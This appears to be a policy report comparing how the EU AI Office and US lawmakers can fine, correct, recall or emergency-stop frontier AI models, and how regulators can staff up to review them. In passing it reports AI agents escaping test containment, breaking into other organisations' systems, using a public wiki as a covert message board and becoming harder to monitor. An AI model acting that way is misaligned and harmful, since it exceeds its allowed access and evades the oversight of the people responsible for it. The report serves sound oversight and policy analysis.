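The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards, before it demands information, access or corrective measures. The dialogue has no time limit, so a case could easily stall at this stage.

The dialogue can also end the case. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The developer in the example might promise to repeat the biological weapons test on every new version and have an outside laboratory check the results. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case. The public would get a better safeguard within months instead of years, but the Commission would not have decided whether skipping the test was illegal, so other developers would learn little about what the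 law requires.

Without an agreement, the Commission can impose measures under Article 93. Its power to order a developer to comply covers Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU, but omits Article 55. The Commission could fine a developer for skipping a test that Article 55 requires, but it could not simply order the developer to run the test. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern.

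Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission must give the developer its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, at least 10 working days to comment beforehand.

In an emergency, the procedural rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence suggests one at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power may be legally weak because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted, and the Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions. It would be better to settle the point by amending the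 Act before an emergency arises.

### Fines, the right to be heard and the courts

To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. The developer sees every document the findings mention, except for other people's business secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, apart from the Commission's internal papers, if they agree not to share it with their client.

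The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. These generous limits mean that nothing forces the Commission to decide quickly.

The cap on fines is oddly low for developers with large investments but little revenue. Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million only for companies with more than €500 million in sales. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales the previous year could not be fined more than €15 million, however serious the breach.

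A developer can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul a recall decision but not replace it with their own, and they usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made an obvious error. Suing does not suspend a recall, so the developer would have to request a suspension separately.

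The process is likely to be slow. The Commission took about two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, and 28 months to fine AliExpress. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would end in 2029, several generations of models later.

### What has happened since August 2026

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had sent several sets of information requests. It had not opened formal proceedings against any AI developer under these rules, or announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

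The first went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. More than 30 providers received one (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office.

The more serious inquiry concerns the summer's testing incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the scientific panel contributed questions. Officials asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment,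 whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. They also want to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

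The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The testing does not appear to be an Article 92 evaluation. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* describes the agency's earlier access to Mythos as an offer from Anthropic.

Any case over the escapes faces a serious legal objection, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, that word would have little effect. But the exemption is in Article 2, which defines the scope of the entire Act, and Article 55 may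 not apply to a model that the company never put on the market. The Commission's argument is more convincing if the model tested was an early version of one that Europeans can now buy.

A late incident report might be easier to prove. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission acknowledged receiving a report about it. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew weeks before the public did, and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If the incident counts as serious, the dispute would mostly be about dates. The Commission could also punish misleading answers to the October requests without first proving that the containment was inadequate.

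### What signing the code of practice changes

The Commission can still investigate a developer that has signed the code and find that it broke the law. DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) notes that signing creates no presumption of conformity. However, according to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Meta is the best-known large developer that has not signed.

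The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Presumably they would lower it for a company that kept most of them, but not for one that signed the code and then ignored it.

The Commission can fine a developer only on the grounds in Article 101, and breaking the code is not one of them. But a signatory has committed itself to specific steps, including the use of outside evaluators, and officials can check its records against those steps. A company that chose its own approach can argue that the approach was good enough, which the AI Office then has to assess from scratch. Signing therefore probably makes a breach easier to prove later, although it brings lighter scrutiny at the start.

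### Is cooperative supervision too soft?

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

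Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

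The AI Office began its dialogues with developers in 2025, when it could not compel anyone to answer. The argument for cooperation is that it produces information sooner. Engineers who do not expect a fine will explain a problem in an hour-long call, whereas a company under investigation has its lawyers review its answers first. A small office also learns from these calls what information to request.

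The record so far only moderately supports this argument. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. After the summer's escapes, the voluntary documents were inadequate, and the formal requests came more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Cooperation seems to work well when a company is asked how it designs its tests, but less well when the answer might show that the company was at fault.

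The Commission also has a political reason to stay in the informal phase. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, and the Commission is responsible for both trade policy and the AI Act. An informal dialogue that produces no result attracts no attention in Washington or in Europe. The Commission does not publish the developer's answers or its own reasons for being satisfied with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is being patient or is reluctant to act. Even when the Commission imposes a fine, Article 101 requires it to inform the board of member states but not the public.

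Officials could set a deadline of, say, 30 days for each dialogue about a suspected breach, after which unanswered questions would automatically become a formal request. This would keep most of the benefits of cooperation. Officials could also publish how many dialogues had ended in a change of practice, a formal request or nothing.

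## Penalties, corrective orders and emergency stops in the United States

American states must go to court to fine a developer, whereas the European Commission can impose fines itself. If an Illinois auditor reports in 2028 that a developer skipped its biological weapons test, the developer will face a fine or order only if the attorney general notices the deviation in a redacted report, decides it is worth a lawsuit and wins the case. California and New York also leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

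### Maximum fines and the enforcement record

The state maximums below come from a comparison by Latham & Watkins, and the federal ones from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
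| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, most violations | $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Bill |

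The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer skipped the same test for four models, an Illinois judge could treat this as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as a first violation and three subsequent ones, with a maximum of $10 million. The developer would probably argue that a violation is not "subsequent" until a court has ruled on the first.

Only California's law applied in 2026, so any state enforcement so far would have to come from California's attorney general. No state's frontier audit requirement has taken effect, so American courts have not yet had to decide whether to treat a missing audit as a serious offence or a paperwork error.

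The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let state attorneys general bring federal cases too. But once the U.S. attorney general sued over a violation, no state could start its own case about it, and any existing state case would be put on hold. The state case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum and prevent the states from pursuing the violation. Requiring a judge to approve such settlements, after hearing from the states, would make this harder.

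### When a fine deters

A fine *F* that a company expects to pay with probability *p* deters a violation worth *G* to it only if

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover can gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. The fine of 3% of turnover in the last row is also hypothetical, and no American law or bill in the table above includes it.

| Fine | Amount | Chance of paying needed to deter |
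|---|---|---|
| One violation at $1 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| 30 days at $1 million a day | $30 million | None is high enough |
| 60 days at $1 million a day | $60 million | Above 83% |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | Above about 8% |

If a violation were worth $50 million to a company, the company would still gain $49 million after paying Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, even if it was certain to be caught. If it also paid $1 million each to California and New York for the same conduct, it would gain $47 million.

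The probability in the formula depends on whether officials discover the skipped test, sue and win. If they have a 40% chance of discovering it, a 50% chance of suing once they know and a 70% chance of winning, the company pays only 14% of the time. The fine would then have to exceed $357 million to deter it. Courts also rarely impose the maximum. If the court imposed a tenth of the 3% fine, the company would pay $60 million, which would deter it only if it expected at least an 83% chance of paying.

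Daily fines work better for some violations than others. A developer that has not hired an auditor is in violation every day until it hires one. But a developer that releases a model without first running a test it had promised could argue that it broke the promise once, on release day, and owes one day's fine of $1 million. The government would reply that the violation continues until the developer runs the test. The FRONTIER Act does not settle this, and the number of days counted could affect the total penalty more than the size of the daily fine.

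Biometric Update expects the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day to "bite even the sector's largest companies". In this example, though, the company would still have a net gain after 49 days, unless a court imposed more than the minimum or enforced the bill's ban on the release.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can reduce the gain itself. If the $50 million came in evenly over 50 days and a judge halted the release on day 10, the company would keep only $10 million. The FRONTIER Act would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions as well as fines. But the court would have to act within days, and a developer with good lawyers could easily spend weeks disputing whether its framework required the test.

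A company can also lose customers when its violation becomes public. If *L* is the profit lost from cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation, the condition becomes *p*(*F* + *L*) > *G*. With a $1 million fine and a 25% chance of exposure, *L* would have to exceed $199 million. A loss that large is plausible for a company that sells to hospitals and banks, which must satisfy their own regulators, but much less likely for one whose customers mostly want the cheapest or most capable model. These losses also depend on customers learning what happened, and the company itself redacts the published audit.

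The condition also assumes that the company calculates its profit calmly. A company that believes it must release a model before a rival to survive may value early release at far more than $50 million. Higher fines would help, but a legislature that wants the test done would do better to give someone the power to order it.

### Corrective orders

Officials who can only fine a developer or ban its model will often do nothing. Suppose an IVO, one of the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, concludes that a developer's biology test is too easy to expose a dangerous model. A fine would punish the company without improving the test, and a ban would take the model away from millions of users because of a fault the company could probably fix in a month.

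A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix a specified failing. Here, officials could tell the developer to repeat the test within 30 days with ten attempts at each question, and to block advanced biology questions until the results were available. The order would cost the company far less than a ban, so officials could use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

The July bill does not provide for such orders outside emergencies. A court could fine a developer for failing to reply to an IVO's recommendations, but not for leaving the fault in place. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had corrected the fault, but could not order the correction.

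*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, summarizes the problem in the heading "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". This slightly understates what the bill would allow, because large developers would have a legal duty to comply with their own frameworks. A judge could therefore order a developer to run a test that it had promised and skipped, but could not require a better test than the one promised.

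Even the official minimum requirements for frameworks might be hard to enforce. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but section 4 of the bill, which contains the duty to have a framework and the fines for breaching it, does not mention those requirements. A developer whose framework did not meet them could argue that it had not violated section 4, a dispute that one added phrase would prevent.

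The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarised in November would add a power to order corrective action, so officials could make the verifier's recommendation legally binding without the developer's agreement. The effect of this power will depend on the full text. If ignoring an order costs $1 million a day, the developer in the example above could still find it cheaper to ignore the order for seven weeks than to delay its release. The fine for disobeying a corrective order should therefore be higher than the fine for the original violation, or grow the longer the company refuses.

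American aviation law has used a similar tool for decades. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive that specifies what owners must inspect, repair or change, and by when. An owner can propose a different fix, which the FAA can approve if it provides an acceptable level of safety. AI developers should have the same option, since their engineers will often know a better solution than officials do.

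Corrective orders also create an accountability problem. If the Under Secretary lacks the staff to question an IVO's recommendations and just signs them, a private organisation will be writing binding rules for AI companies. Officials should therefore have to give their own reasons for each order, and the developer should be able to challenge the order.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

For the most urgent dangers, the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. The procedure has seven steps:

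1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another on materially the same facts.
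4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
5. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, but only after deciding any hearing the developer requested. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal, for up to 90 more, needs a new finding based on current facts.
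6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Either side can then appeal.
7. Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least every six months.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it made the request on the last day, a decision would be due by 10 April. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, so the Secretary could have as few as five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order issued on 15 April would expire on 14 July unless the Secretary renewed it.

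An order can be much narrower than a shutdown. It could cut off particular users, stop one dangerous use or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards. It would also cover altered versions of the model, so a company could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift all or part of an order, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

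An order requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but the bill defines this loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of a disaster, so a Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model exists, even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, an official could use the emergency power against almost any model that poses such a risk. The definition should refer to how soon the harm could happen.

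The bill also gives the Secretary an odd reason not to publish methods for assessing these risks. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, which the assessment must then apply. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the official most likely to have expert staff, but can overrule that official's objections.

### Rival shutdown proposals

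Other politicians have proposed shutdown powers since an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems in July.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, July 2026, revised in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | House bill, July 2026 |
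| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | A serious and immediate danger | Outline, 19 November 2026 |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Report, 18 November 2026 |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act focuses on whether a company is technically able to obey a stop order. It would require developers to maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a stop. A company without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new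 bipartisan bill* (2026). At $20 million a day, the fines would exceed the $50 million gain in the earlier example by the third day.

The technical requirement addresses a weakness that showed in June, when Anthropic had to cut off everybody because it could not block only foreign users. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow restrictions, but the Secretary can use them only if the developer has built the means to apply them. Requiring developers to be able to block particular users or functions might prevent more unnecessary damage than requiring an off switch, which companies that run models on their own servers mostly have already.

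Neither bill can do much about copies that the developer doesn't control. If a company has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, an order can stop the company from hosting the model but can't delete it from other people's computers. For such models, officials would have to act before release.

Another limit is that the Kill Switch bill would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, according to Politico's reading of the text, reproduced in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Like the audit thresholds, this would exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers any developer that has begun training a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

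If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could ask a court to block a shutdown order from Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure.

The same clause would discourage another export-control letter like June's, though officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

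Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published only an outline of their SAFE AI Act. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the legal text keeps those words, its test will be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, which is "present or impending" risk. The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

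California's recommendations go furthest. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

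A California order could have effects worldwide, because several leading developers have their headquarters in the state. The July FRONTIER Act might not prevent such an order. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it does not list emergency shutdowns, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. A state could therefore order a developer to switch off a model that federal officials had decided to leave running.

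### Acting too late and acting for the wrong reasons

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows what can happen when officials with emergency powers wait. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but left the faulty software in place. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had done so.

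The FAA had the legal power, decades of experience and a quantitative estimate of the danger. A Secretary of Commerce would have much less experience and evidence to rely on, and AI companies may reveal little. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complain in their September letter to Senate leaders that companies have not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models. If officials have to wait for proof of danger, they may not act until after a disaster has happened.

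But a government that can stop a model could also use that power to ruin the company that sells it. If all of a developer's $20 billion in yearly turnover depended on one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $2.5 billion in sales. A president who wanted a developer to drop a contract term or fire a critic might only need to mention the possibility of a suspension. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives real grounds for this worry.

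The bill's time limits and reports to Congress would help, but the protection is weakest during those first 45 days. The Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing or chooses the official who conducts it. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary is required to publish only final orders, so the public might not learn why a model had become unavailable. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on it.

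The size of a restriction matters as much as its speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full suspension costs $2.5 billion and a narrow restriction, such as blocking advanced biology questions, costs $25 million. Considering only money, a full suspension would not be worthwhile to prevent $1 billion of property damage, the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, even if the damage were certain. The narrow restriction would be worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing that damage. For a trillion-dollar disaster, a full suspension would be worthwhile at a chance above 0.25%. Counting deaths would justify acting at lower probabilities, but the example shows why officials should normally start with the narrowest restriction that would work.

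The danger of delay justifies letting the Secretary act before a court has ruled, but not blocking court review for 45 days. Congress could let a federal judge review a provisional order within a week while the order stayed in force. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary had real evidence of an urgent danger and had considered a narrower restriction, not how dangerous the model was. This review would not delay a Secretary who had good evidence, and it would force one who was using the power to settle a political dispute to explain the order to a judge within days.

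## Building technical expertise in public bodies

An official who suspends a model may have to explain the evidence to a judge within weeks, which is hard if only a contractor or the developer understands it. A public body can contract out most of the testing, but it needs its own staff to set the criteria, judge whether a test method is sound, notice what a report omits, repeat important tests and defend the decision in court.

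### What a regulator has to do itself

Setting criteria comes first because every later step depends on them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish safety information under "clear standards developed by policymakers". An agency with nobody who can write a standard for biological weapons tests will probably adopt one that a developer or auditor has drafted.

Someone at the agency also has to judge the method. In the running example, that person would ask why the developer allowed the model only one attempt at each question, whether the questions cover the hardest steps in making a pathogen, and whether people can already find the answers with a search engine.

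Omissions are harder to notice because the report gives no sign of them. New York City's consumer department missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found in the same bias audits, and it never asked the city's technology experts for help. Its staff needed enough knowledge to recognise when to consult an expert.

Repeating a test takes more than running the developer's script again. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because a flawed question can also make it fail. An agency that skipped this work could easily record a low score and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

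A contractor can testify in court about the result of a test, but only the agency can explain why that result justified an order and why a narrower order would not have been enough. A judge may well overturn a decision if the officials who signed it cannot answer the developer's experts.

### Staff and budgets

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The £120 million is a total rather than an annual amount.

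ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP's figure is $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 specialists if none of it went to computing.

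CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is now also CAISI's acting director. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

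The administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $115 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

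IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards but only $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests. IFP expects a finished test to need no major changes for many years. That looks optimistic, because officials learn little from a test of dangerous abilities once every new model passes it.

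The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office's total includes lawyers and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission, so the size of the safety unit is a better guide to how much testing the office could do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares an older figure for the office's budget, €46.5 million from 2025, with the £100 million that the British institute started with.

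The AI Office is still growing. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people, and *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that recruitment was continuing in August 2026. But the 53 posts were for new tasks, including centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. The new hires may not include anyone who can test a frontier model.

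In the American states, the reports go to bodies that mainly do other work. California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois emergency management agency mostly deal with disasters such as fires and floods. New York's law assigns the work to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Comparable figures for their AI staff are not readily available. The best clue to what a state might spend is California's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for its register of AI auditors. At IFP's federal rate, that would pay for 14 to 28 specialists, although running a register mostly requires administrators.

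### Pay

| Employer | Yearly pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |
| CAISI | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale (2025) |
| AI Office, contract staff | From roughly €50,000 in basic pay, before allowances |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness (advertised December 2025) | $555,000 plus equity |

OpenAI's post was senior, since the head of preparedness runs the company's work on severe risks. But in 2025 leading developers also commonly advertised salaries of more than $300,000, before equity, for ordinary research engineers. A public body that competes on salary alone will lose most of the people it wants.

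The top salary at Britain's AI Security Institute is about $196,000, almost exactly the ordinary federal maximum, so pay per person cannot explain why the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff while CAISI could not afford half that number. The institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical roles offers early access to models, plenty of computing and opportunities to publish. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which probably makes it less attractive to scientists. Public bodies are also competing with each other, as Transformer found at least two people who had moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025.

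### How many reviewers would an agency need?

Suppose a country has ten frontier developers, each with four major releases a year, and a proper review of each release takes 20 person-weeks. The agency then needs 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 person-weeks a year, or about 18 full-time reviewers if each works 45 weeks. All these inputs are assumptions, and the number of reviewers changes considerably with them.

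| Assumption | Staff person-weeks | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 800 | 18 |
| Releases double | 1,600 | 36 |
| Contractors do half the work | 400 | 9 |
| Contractors do half, and staff spend one day supervising each contracted week | 480 | 11 |
| Releases double and contractors do half | 800 | 18 |

At $350,000 each, 18 reviewers would cost $6.3 million a year and 36 would cost $12.6 million. CAISI's whole $10 million allocation would cover 18 reviewers but not 36.

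The figure of 20 person-weeks is the least certain input. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI involved six people for four months, which is about 100 person-weeks if all of them worked on it full time. Forty reviews of that depth would need 89 reviewers.

An agency staffed for the average workload would also face queues. If each review has to finish within four weeks, it needs five people, so 18 reviewers can handle three reviews at once. About three would be under way on average, but if release dates were random, there would be four or more at once over a third of the time. The real peaks could be higher because developers often respond to each other's launches. The agency would have to hire more reviewers than the average workload requires, let some releases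 wait, or review some of them less thoroughly.

Reviewing releases is also only part of the job, and the 18 reviewers would have no time for the rest, which includes writing criteria, licensing verifiers, investigating whistleblowers' complaints and preparing for court.

According to Christoph, the European think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget of the whole AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. His account does not explain how Pour Demain reached that number.

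The figure of 160 is at least plausible. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers. If 30 providers each had four releases a year, and each release needed 20 person-weeks of review, the office would need 53 reviewers, more than its safety unit seems to have. Many of those providers make less capable models and would need lighter reviews. But the office also needs investigators and lawyers, and deeper reviews of the few riskiest models could easily occupy the rest of the 160.

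### Recruiting, borrowing and sharing experts

Paying specialists more costs less than it might seem, because an agency needs so few of them. Raising 18 salaries by $150,000 each would cost $2.7 million a year before benefits, about a tenth of CAISI's proposed budget. IFP notes that CAISI can already use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary maximum. Fairness is the harder problem, since an agency would be paying a young engineer far more than that engineer's manager.

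The British institute reduces this problem by splitting pay into a base salary and a technical allowance. At the highest level, staff receive a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, which saves the government about £20,000 a year on each of these posts. Staff one level down receive the same base, so the whole difference in pay between the two levels is for technical skill. Other governments could copy this without rewriting their general pay scales.

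Secondments, in which another employer lends its staff, bring in experts quickly. IFP suggests temporary assignments from other federal agencies and from outside government, but calls such measures piecemeal and says they would not be enough for even a minimal CAISI. Turnover would also reduce capacity. If all 18 reviewers served two-year terms and each replacement took three months to become useful, nine would leave each year and the office would lose about an eighth of its capacity. Secondments from developers could also give those companies influence over the office.

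Agencies can use outside contractors for skills they rarely need. One that assesses biological risk a few times a year, for example, does not need its own secure laboratory. IFP expects CAISI to develop its biological, chemical and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have experts, and it sets contracting and grants at 10% of staff and overhead costs. A much larger share could leave the agency without staff who can judge the quality of contractors' work, and the best contractors might already be working for the developers.

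Governments could save much more staff time by dividing the tests among themselves. Suppose five governments each reviewed eight of the 40 releases in full and spent two person-weeks checking each of the other 32 reviews. Each would need 224 person-weeks, or five reviewers instead of 18. Christoph describes a network of governments, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, the US and the EU, that is working on common evaluation methods and documentation standards.

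Sharing methods is much easier than sharing results. A developer may object to one government passing its secrets to four others, and the NSA will not share its classified benchmark freely. Each government would also need enough of the evidence to defend a decision in its own courts. If the reviewing country made a mistake, all five could repeat it, so the two weeks of checking shouldn't be the first thing cut when budgets are tight.

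AI tools could make the biggest difference to the 20 person-weeks, because so much of a review is reading. Suppose an agency has 100,000 transcripts and a model flags 1,000 as suspicious. Staff can read those 1,000, but they also need to estimate how many bad transcripts the tool missed. If they read 300 of the other 99,000, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad transcripts is about 1%, so as many as 990 could still be bad. The tool makes the review feasible, but the agency cannot treat the unflagged transcripts as clean. It should also avoid relying on a tool made by the developer under review, since the tool might miss the same misbehaviour the developer missed.

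### Charging developers for oversight

Fees on developers could pay for this without using tax money that schools or hospitals need. If ten developers shared IFP's $84 million budget equally, each would pay $8.4 million a year. That is 0.08% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 1.7% for one with $500 million, so a charge in proportion to revenue or AI spending would be fairer.

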